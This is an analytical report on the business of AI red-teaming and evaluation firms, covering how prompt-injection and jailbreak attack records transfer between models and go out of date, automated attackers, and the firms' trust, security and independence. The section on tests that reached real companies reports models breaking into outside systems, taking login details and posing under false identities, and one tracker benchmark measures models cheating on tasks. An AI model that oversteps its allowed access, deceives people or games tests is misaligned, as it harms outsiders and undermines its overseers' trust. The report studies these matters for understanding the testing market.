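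A competitor can't get eight years of observations of real offenders by holding a contest. These observations may also go out of date more slowly than Gray Swan's archive, because fraudsters' aims probably change less from year to year than AI models do.

But an archive collected for one business may be less useful in another. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up (not Elon Musk's xAI) whose software arranged meetings by email. Google had a vast number of emails and calendars, but x.ai's founder said Google had no relevant data because none of it showed people negotiating with a software agent. Alice's older records may likewise show how fraudsters write to their victims but contain little about hijacking an agent that can issue refunds.

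Alice said in August 2026 that it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue and that its AI business had grown by more than 500% in two years. It did not say how much of this revenue came from AI. If AI revenue was $2 million two years earlier, it would now be at least $12 million, about an eighth of the total. If it was $10 million, it would now be at least $60 million, well over half.

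Investors put $140 million into the company that month. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the deal valued Alice at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*). These valuations are 7 to 10 times recurring revenue, but they cover both businesses, so they don't show how much the AI work or the archive is worth.

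Alice says it works with eight of the ten leading AI developers. Some of them, including Google, also use it to police their platforms, so an existing supplier relationship could explain some of those sales just as well as its archive of past attacks does.

### Attacks on one model often work on others

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their contest and reran them on the 13 original models and two others. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model.

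Attacks that had beaten a strong model were much more useful than the rest. Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The result is based on only 44 attacks, and contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which may have exaggerated how well attacks transfer. Gray Swan, which ran the study, also sells products built on such records. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern in the spring 2025 contest, and so did *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a study of agents that browse the web. In the web study, attacks that beat GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time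 on average, while many attacks on weaker models failed against the strongest.

A few records of successful attacks on robust models can be worth more than a large archive. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and only around 60 succeeded. To collect more of these records, a testing firm needs skilled attackers and access to the most robust models. Access to unreleased models depends on developers' goodwill.

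### Attacks go out of date

Dziemian and colleagues' rerun also shows that records can lose their value quickly. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Other research also suggests that known attacks become less effective over time. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer ones. Most of the 28 known jailbreaks used in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) do not get past the filters that now protect commercial models, although its researchers expect similar attacks to return.

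Newer models can be easier to attack than older ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two families of attack on three Claude models. Attacks succeeded in 8.2% of attempts on the newest, Fable 5.1, and 2.7% on Fable 5. Testing with an archive of old attacks might have missed this difference. A family of fixed attacks almost never worked on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and nearly all the successful attacks on those two models used methods that adapt or persuade.

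Developers buy attack records partly to train their models to resist those attacks, so a testing firm's best customers help make its records obsolete. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) shows how well training against attacks can work. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had used automated attackers in training several successive models.

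Records of past attacks stay useful longer if a firm's customers run more vulnerable models. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, but an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A bank that runs a model like Nvidia's on its own computers could still learn a lot from attacks that a leading developer has already dealt with.

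### How quickly could a newcomer catch up?

In an invented example, a firm adds 50,000 useful attack records with each generation of models, while half of its existing records stop being useful. Its stock levels off at about 100,000, where losses equal additions. A firm that is fifty generations old therefore has only slightly more useful records than one that is five generations old.

A newcomer that collects at the same rate has 50,000 records after one generation. It loses half of them in the next and adds another 50,000, which gives it 75,000. After three generations it has 87,500. In general:

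newcomer's stock ÷ established firm's stock = 1 − (share that survives)^(number of generations)

The newcomer catches up much more slowly if records last longer. The last row of the table uses the fall in attack success between the two Gemini models as a rough guide to how many records expire.

| Share of records that expire each generation | Established firm's stock | Newcomer's stock after three generations | Newcomer's stock as a share of the established firm's |
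|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500,000 | 135,500 | 27% |
| 50% | 100,000 | 87,500 | 87.5% |
| 64% | 78,100 | 74,500 | 95% |

If half the records expire with each generation, continuing to collect matters more than having started early. An established firm that stopped collecting would have only 12,500 useful records left after three generations, far fewer than the newcomer.

The newcomer may struggle to collect records as fast as the established firm, though. If it collects only 10,000 per generation, its stock will level off at 20,000 and never catch up. In this example, Gray Swan's community of contestants, its sponsors and its access to unreleased models matter more than its existing million records, because they determine how fast it can replace those records.

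### Who may reuse a finding?

A testing firm can use what it learns from one customer to serve another only if its contracts allow it. Under Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), customers own their inputs to its online services and the outputs, but Gray Swan may use both to improve its services unless it agrees otherwise with the customer. Each side must keep the other's confidential information secret for five years, or longer for trade secrets. These standard terms favour reusing what Gray Swan learns across customers, but a large developer probably negotiates its own.

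Developers have good reason to ask for stricter terms, such as OpenAI's limits on commercial use of testers' findings, because an unrepaired weakness in an unreleased model is valuable to criminals and competitors. Contestants in Gray Swan's private contests are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Kahn. Schwartz would not tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested.

If a contract forbids a firm from reusing its findings for other customers, the firm can still use them to do better work for the same customer. Hagiu and Wright call this "within-user learning". It makes an existing customer less likely to leave, because a new supplier would have to start again, but it doesn't help the firm win new customers. Investors who expect every new customer to strengthen the product are assuming that the firm can use what it learns from one customer to serve others.

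Gray Swan also gives away some of the attack data it collects. After the hidden-instructions contest, it gave participating developers the data on their own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers customers raw data from their tests. A developer that buys many tests can build its own archive. It would still lack most of the attacks on its rivals' models, but it may not need those to fix its own models.

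Rival testing firms get much less. Gray Swan released the contest software but published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. But contestants can take their experience elsewhere. Gray Swan's 2025 rules banned them from sharing attacks until it had awarded a contest's prizes, which suggests they could usually share them afterwards.

### Automated attackers

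A newcomer might not need other firms' records of past attacks if software can produce new attacks cheaply. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. It combined publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those two was put above $14,200.

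Attack records for weak models are therefore easy to replace, but this search could not replace those for the strongest models. More advanced automated attackers have had better results. OpenAI trained one, GPT-Red, by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI rebuilt the hidden-instructions contest on its own systems to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

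The comparison may be unfair to people if the human results came from the original contest, because GPT-5.1 joined that contest partway through and received fewer attempts than the other models. Training GPT-Red also took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs after a model's initial training, which few testing firms could afford. Still, the gap is large, and OpenAI announced the result only two months after Forbes described human data as Gray Swan's advantage.

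University researchers have since built an effective attacker from a small open-weight model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested it on 560 cases of hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45% against GPT-5.6-Terra, while two earlier automated methods never succeeded against either. They also published their code. A newcomer could start from work like this without holding a contest, although it would still have to pay for access to the target models.

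### Does attacking skill last longer than the attacks?

Gray Swan can argue that its old attacks remain useful even after they all stop working, because it trains Shade on them and that training may still help Shade attack models.

Yin and colleagues' results support this. Their attacker succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a next-generation model it had never been trained on. Against another new model, Muse-Spark-1.2, it succeeded in 35.5% of cases at first and 82.3% after further training. A firm that already has a good attacker can therefore adapt it to a new model instead of starting again. The results also weaken Gray Swan's position, because the researchers built an attacker that works on newer models without using Gray Swan's million records.

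Attacking skill can go out of date too. After OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against the new model. But two months later, in a different kind of test, Yin and colleagues' attacker beat two other models in the GPT-5.6 family. Developers that train against their own attacker may still be vulnerable to an outsider's, which gives them a reason to keep hiring outside firms.

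Skilled people are also becoming harder to find. Fredrikson told Kahn in October 2026 that attacking models now takes much more technical expertise than it did in 2024, when Gray Swan's best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants now have to set up complicated test environments and hide instructions where an agent will find them, and Fredrikson said fewer people are both able and willing to do this. Gray Swan's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, measured by participation in its chat channel, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep people involved.

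This helps Gray Swan against new firms, which would have to recruit from a smaller pool and build realistic environments before they could collect any attacks. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and a competitor would need time to build a similar route from beginner to paid tester.

But Gray Swan's supply of records is also at risk. If the established firm in the invented example could collect only 25,000 records per generation instead of 50,000, its stock would shrink towards 50,000, however many it had collected when attacks were easy. Harder attacks also make automated attackers more attractive, because a developer can run one all day without keeping a community interested.

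A competitor may not need 15,000 people either. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of similar attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single contestant. A rival that hired a few such people could gain much of the skill that Gray Swan gets from its contestants. If Bettridge's $10,000 is typical of what good contestants earn in a year, the rival could easily offer them more.

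## What else protects a testing firm from competitors?

A rival that hired Gray Swan's best contestants would still need a developer to trust it with an unreleased model. That trust, and the security, staff and working relationships behind it, may protect a testing firm better than its tests or attack records. But a firm can lose that trust much faster than it built it, and both Irregular and METR put theirs at risk in 2026.

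### Early access and the cost of security

A firm with early access can publish its findings on the day a model comes out, when the most people are paying attention. Rivals without access can't start testing until then.

To get the same access, a rival has to show developers that it can keep secrets. METR described its precautions in February 2026. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. They call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the room knows which model it is. New employees practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns staff about the names of calendar events, because these appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. It also restricts which devices can log in and tests its security at least once a year.

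A well-funded rival could copy all of this, but the cost changes little with the number of customers. Suppose a firm needs three security staff at $200,000 a year each. That adds $30,000 to the cost of each engagement if the firm does twenty a year, but $150,000 if it does only four, which is three times the profit on the $450,000 test in the earlier example. Large accounting and security firms already employ such people, so they could enter the market more cheaply than a start-up.

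Developers can also give more testing firms early access, which can reduce an established firm's advantage even if that firm has done nothing wrong. A developer that relies on one tester for an important risk is vulnerable if that tester raises its fees or makes a serious mistake, so it has some reason to help a second firm qualify.

### Citations as advertising

Most test reports are confidential, so a firm needs other ways to show future customers what it can do. One of the best ways is a mention in a developer's system card, because it shows that a demanding customer chose the firm. Gray Swan offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and says developers cite its evaluations more than those of any other red-teaming partner, though it gives no count.

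A citation gives the developer credibility and advertises the tester, so a new firm may accept a lower fee in return for one. If it charged $400,000 for the $450,000 test, it would give up its entire $50,000 profit. A later engagement that reuses the same simulated network would earn $194,000, so the discount pays for itself if the citation raises the chance of winning such an engagement by about 26 percentage points. But the developer decides what goes into its system card and can drop the tester from the next one. The old citation could also embarrass the tester if the model later causes harm that the test missed.

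Testers also advertise their rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research refuses payment that depends on its findings, as well as grants and investments from organisations it expects to evaluate. It also bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest. A rival could adopt the same rules quickly, but it would need years to build up a record of unwelcome findings, which is better evidence that a firm follows its rules.

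### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes safety scores for models from many developers, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chip company Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public evaluations itself, has full control over the findings and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone may reuse the results if they credit the company, so each reuse advertises Gray Swan.

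The tracker ranks some of Gray Swan's customers and sponsors. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's models took the top four places, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of cases. OpenAI was Gray Swan's first customer, and Kolter has roles at both.

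Other results make favouritism look less likely. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, even though Google DeepMind had helped sponsor Gray Swan's October contest. Another Google model was the hardest to mislead with hidden instructions, and a model from Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on the tracker, was the easiest.

Customers could still have an advantage even without favouritism. A developer that trains on the attack data it receives from Gray Swan's contests may get better at resisting attacks in general, or only those in Gray Swan's style, and its score would improve either way.

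A low score could also bring Gray Swan business, because it gives the developer a reason to buy the company's private tests. If the score then rises, competitors may suspect that the developer paid for the improvement. Gray Swan could make that suspicion easier to judge by stating beside each score whether the developer is a customer.

A rival could start its own tracker, as FAR.AI has done for jailbreaks, and would pay mainly for model usage and staff time. But journalists and buyers have little use for many competing rankings, so the best-known one will probably get most of the attention until its publisher makes a bad mistake.

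### Tests that reached real companies

In summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests by Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had compromised three organisations' systems, the earliest in April (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website, and OpenAI disclosed this six days later (OpenAI, 2026). Meta gave few details about its case.

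Irregular meant to run its tests inside a simulated network, but a configuration error gave the models internet access, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. The models did harm outsiders, taking login details and reaching a database in live use.

In explaining the incident, Irregular said it had missed the real domain when it chose the name, but also warned that new domains can appear after a test is written. Woodward, a professor quoted by The Record, pointed out that only one of these could have caused the incident and that Irregular did not specify which. Rechecking names before each run, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would directly address only domains that appear later. Woodward also thought Irregular's reassurance about customers' systems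 could mislead readers, since the victims were not customers.

These incidents are expensive to detect. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If a tester spent 20 minutes reading each run, at the earlier rate of $9,000 a week, finding one incident would cost at least $750,000 on average, more than the whole fee in the earlier example. Software could do most of the reading, but ordinary security monitoring is poorly suited to this because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker.

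Customers' deadlines make careful review harder. Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. A rival could offer slower tests with more human checks, but a developer with a fixed release date might not buy them.

It is still unsettled who should pay for the damage. The website's owner could blame Irregular, which ran the test environment, or the developer, which supplied a model with reduced safeguards. A contract between those two might settle how they divide the cost, but the owner never signed it. Irregular said the site lacked several common protections. That might matter in a dispute over damages, although the owner had not agreed to be tested. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular mentioned compensation in its account. The incidents give insurers a rare concrete example of what a claim against a testing firm might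 look like.

Irregular seems to have kept its customers. OpenAI said it would continue the partnership while reviewing how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. By September, Irregular was reporting more work from large developers.

One reason may be that developers could not be confident that another tester, or their own staff, would do better than Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access, found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its tests. The most serious was a failed attempt to influence real open-source developers under false identities, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. OpenAI's models had also reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own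 testing.

Even so, one faulty test environment caused trouble with three of Irregular's largest customers within days. A firm with many clients can withstand losing one over a harsh report, but a mistake in a shared test can damage its relationships with all of them at once.

The incidents also created work for other outsiders. OpenAI (2026) brought in CrowdStrike, a large security company, to check its understanding of the Hugging Face incident, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to assess how its models had behaved. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A firm with a good reputation can therefore gain from a competitor's failure.

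### METR's near misses

On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it for three weeks. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for a way in. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but some sensitive model output had accidentally been accessible in principle.

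The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, more than the $450,000 fee for the hypothetical test. METR didn't have to pay for it because a developer had provided the credits for free. That was also one reason METR was slow to notice the theft, since it saw no growing bill and the key had no spending limit. Free model access can weaken a tester's financial controls as well as its independence.

By February METR had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date. A rival can buy the same kind of audit, but the March theft shows why developers might want more evidence than a certificate. A researcher had put the key on a personal system outside METR's infrastructure, where good central controls gave little protection.

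The attackers who targeted METR in May may have been looking for access to advanced models, so any tester with such access could be a target. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and expanded its work with an outside security firm. New firms will probably have to spend more on security to enter the market as models become more valuable to criminals.

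METR's openness about both incidents could strengthen its reputation, because partners can see what it got wrong and what it changed. Before publishing the post, METR showed it to several AI companies and made minor wording changes after their comments. That is reasonable for a report involving their confidential data, but it also shows how much a tester's public statements can depend on the companies that give it access.

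### Scarce staff

A few people may have much of a testing firm's skill, so a rival can gain that skill by hiring them. AI developers can hire them too, usually at higher pay. A testing firm can make itself more attractive to researchers by letting them publish or giving them early access to models.

A buyer can also acquire a whole team at once. Promptfoo had 23 employees when it agreed to join OpenAI, and Dreadnode's staff are due to join CrowdStrike's research laboratory. Such a deal rewards the founders and investors, but the firm's customers may have to look for another independent team.

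### Switching costs

A customer may stay with a testing firm because switching is a nuisance. A bank that runs a firm's tests before every release has test cases, scoring rules and reports saved in that firm's format. If two engineers, who each cost $4,000 a week, needed four weeks to move everything, switching would cost $32,000. The bank may not bother to switch to a rival that charges $15,000 a year less, because it would need more than two years to get its money back.

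This protection is weakening because AI coding agents are good at converting files and rewriting small programs. If an agent reduced the engineers' work by 80%, switching would cost $6,400 plus the agent's fee, and the bank would recover that in about five months. The bank would still have to check that the new tests find the same faults.

A rival can help customers switch faster by reading the old supplier's file formats and running both sets of tests side by side. Open-source software makes this easier because anyone can examine how it works. A supplier can also drive customers away, for example by raising prices sharply or being bought by one of their competitors.

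### Helping to write the rules

A firm that helps write a standard learns early what buyers will ask for, and can make sure it fits the firm's methods. After the summer's incidents, Irregular began work on a white paper about running hacking tests safely, and OpenAI agreed to take part. Irregular has learned a lot from its mistakes, but it also benefits from standards it can easily meet. Competitors and government institutes will have more reason to trust the result if they help write it.

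Gray Swan may instead gain protection through its work with Nvidia. Nvidia's Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for companies that use open-weight models, includes the 12 benchmarks the two firms developed together. If companies adopt it, many engineers will come across Gray Swan's methods without having chosen the firm.

Published standards also help rivals, who can design products to meet them. CrowdStrike plans to sort Dreadnode's findings into categories from several public frameworks, including OWASP's lists of AI risks. Shared categories make it easier for customers to compare reports from different suppliers, which weakens the advantage of a private method.

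### Free tools

Four widely used tools are free. Nvidia's garak sends a model many known kinds of attack and records which ones work. Microsoft's PyRIT helps red teams automate their attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a framework for building and running evaluations. Promptfoo's free version includes all of its evaluation features, according to Sacra.

None of these tools' owners needs to make money from testing. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft sells software and computing, taxpayers fund the institute, and OpenAI sells access to models. The owners can therefore keep the tools free for as long as they like, so a start-up has to sell more than the ability to send attacks to a model.

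However, free software still takes staff time. Enkrypt AI's listed subscription costs $25,000 a year, about the same as six weeks of work by an engineer who costs $4,000 a week. A bank that spends two weeks a year setting up and running garak therefore saves money, but one that spends three months writing attacks, correcting the automatic grades and preparing reports would probably be better off with the subscription, if the subscription covers most of that work.

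Free tools also lower costs for testing firms, which can run evaluations with Inspect and spend their time on the tasks, but every new competitor can make the same saving.

Some paid suppliers use free tests to find customers. In December 2026 Anaconda, which supplies software packages to data scientists and AI engineers, launched a free safety check built on Enkrypt AI's product. Customers who need more than a limited number of tests have to subscribe, according to Help Net Security's *Anaconda Vulnerability Remediation tests Python security fixes in customer environments* (2026). Anaconda advertised the check with a finding that 48% of more than 64,000 MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools, had vulnerabilities. Two months earlier it had cited 73%, from a scan of about 25,000 servers. The difference may come from the choice of servers or the definition of a vulnerability,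 so a bank can't learn much about its own risk from either figure.

### Developers' own teams

A developer's own staff can test a model from the first day of training, without waiting for access or negotiating a contract. They also know how their colleagues built it and can use more computing power than most outside firms could afford, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

The direct savings from testing in-house may be modest. If a developer bought eight tests a year at $450,000 each and could do the same work at the testing firm's cost, it would save only the firm's profit of $50,000 per test, or $400,000 a year. Secrecy and speed are probably stronger reasons to use its own team, which can retest as soon as engineers change the model.

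Developers will therefore probably run routine and repeated tests themselves and hire outsiders to check disputed claims, supply unusual skills and compare their models with rivals' unreleased ones. A testing firm that mainly sells a routine test is in the weakest position, because its customer can learn the method from the first few reports.

### Security companies that bundle testing

Large security companies already have customers, sales staff and a place in their customers' budgets. CrowdStrike launched a red-teaming service for AI in November 2024 (SecurityInfoWatch, *CrowdStrike launches AI Red Team Services to secure AI systems*, 2024) and sold it alongside Falcon, its security platform. In 2025 it agreed to buy Pangea, which makes guardrails for AI applications, for a reported $260 million (CRN, *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea*, 2025).

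Suppose a bank already pays a security company $500,000 a year, and the company offers automated AI tests for another $20,000. A specialist charges $60,000. To choose the specialist, the bank has to believe that the specialist's tests are worth $40,000 more, approve a new supplier, and give it access to the bank's systems. The security company might even offer the tests at a loss if their findings help it sell protection.

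Several buyers have obtained testing technology by acquiring the firms that made it:

| Firm | Buyer | Announced | Price | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler | 3 November 2025 | Not disclosed | Complete |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 9 March 2026 | Not disclosed | Complete |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | No public figure | Complete |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | 3 November 2026 | About $95 million, reported | Agreed; due to close by 31 January 2027 |

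Zscaler, a cloud security company, bought SPLX, whose software finds the AI systems a company is using, attacks them automatically and helps to govern them (Zscaler (2025)). SPLX was only about two years old, according to CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance*. A bank that uses SPLX's software to test an agent it built is still using an outside company's software. But if the bank also relies on Zscaler to protect that agent, Zscaler is testing its own product.

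CrowdStrike's purchase of Dreadnode would create the same conflict. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attack strategies and ranks the faults it finds. CrowdStrike (2026) plans to turn those findings into recommended rules for its protection software and use the test data to improve its own AI models. It would also gain Dreadnode's research team.

CrowdStrike has not disclosed what it will pay for Dreadnode and Fiddler AI, which monitors agents in use. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $95 million for Dreadnode and about $400 million for Fiddler, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Dreadnode had raised $14 million in early 2025, so its investors may do well. The gap between the two prices fits the idea that continuous monitoring is a better business than testing, but Fiddler was five years older and may have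 had more revenue.

When Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI, it gained security tests and runtime protection for the developers who already use its packages. Anaconda said that Enkrypt AI's existing products, plans and support would not change, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*. By October, Anaconda was offering red teaming across more than 300 categories of attack on its own platform (Help Net Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026)). Enkrypt AI is still an outside tester for a bank that buys only its tests. But if the bank builds its agent with Anaconda's tools and approved models, Enkrypt AI is partly checking its owner's work.

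### Promptfoo after the OpenAI deal

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises the hardest questions about independence, because OpenAI makes the models that many of Promptfoo's customers test. OpenAI (2026) wanted automated red teaming and reporting inside Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo said that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, with 130,000 active each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it.

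Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the software open source, continue serving customers and support models from many developers. In a commentary on the deal, TinyFish argues that Promptfoo's neutrality was its real product and that OpenAI's interests will gradually outweigh the promises. TinyFish notes that an OpenAI model grades the results by default and that OpenAI had not announced a formal separation between the free project and its commercial platform.

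The change may be small for a bank that runs Promptfoo on its own computers. The bank was always testing itself, and its engineers can read the open code to see which attacks the software runs and choose a different model to grade the answers. The risk is greater for a bank that shares its results through the paid service, because those results could reveal weaknesses in a model made by one of OpenAI's rivals. That bank would want a contract that prevents OpenAI's model teams from using the results.

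Promptfoo is no longer a third party when it tests a system that runs on an OpenAI model. If the bank builds its agent on Frontier, OpenAI supplies the model, the platform and the tests. OpenAI may well find and fix more faults this way, but a regulator that wants independent evidence would need to get it from someone else.

The free licence gives users some protection. If OpenAI neglected rival models, other engineers could copy the code and maintain their own version. TinyFish points out that they would also have to replace a community of 248 contributors, which is much harder than copying the software. A competing start-up could do some of that work and advertise that no AI developer owns it, though a developer could later offer to buy it too.

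A testing firm can also fail without a rival buying it. Yupp, like Arena, asked visitors to compare answers from different AI models. It closed in March 2026, three months before Arena reported its $100 million run rate.
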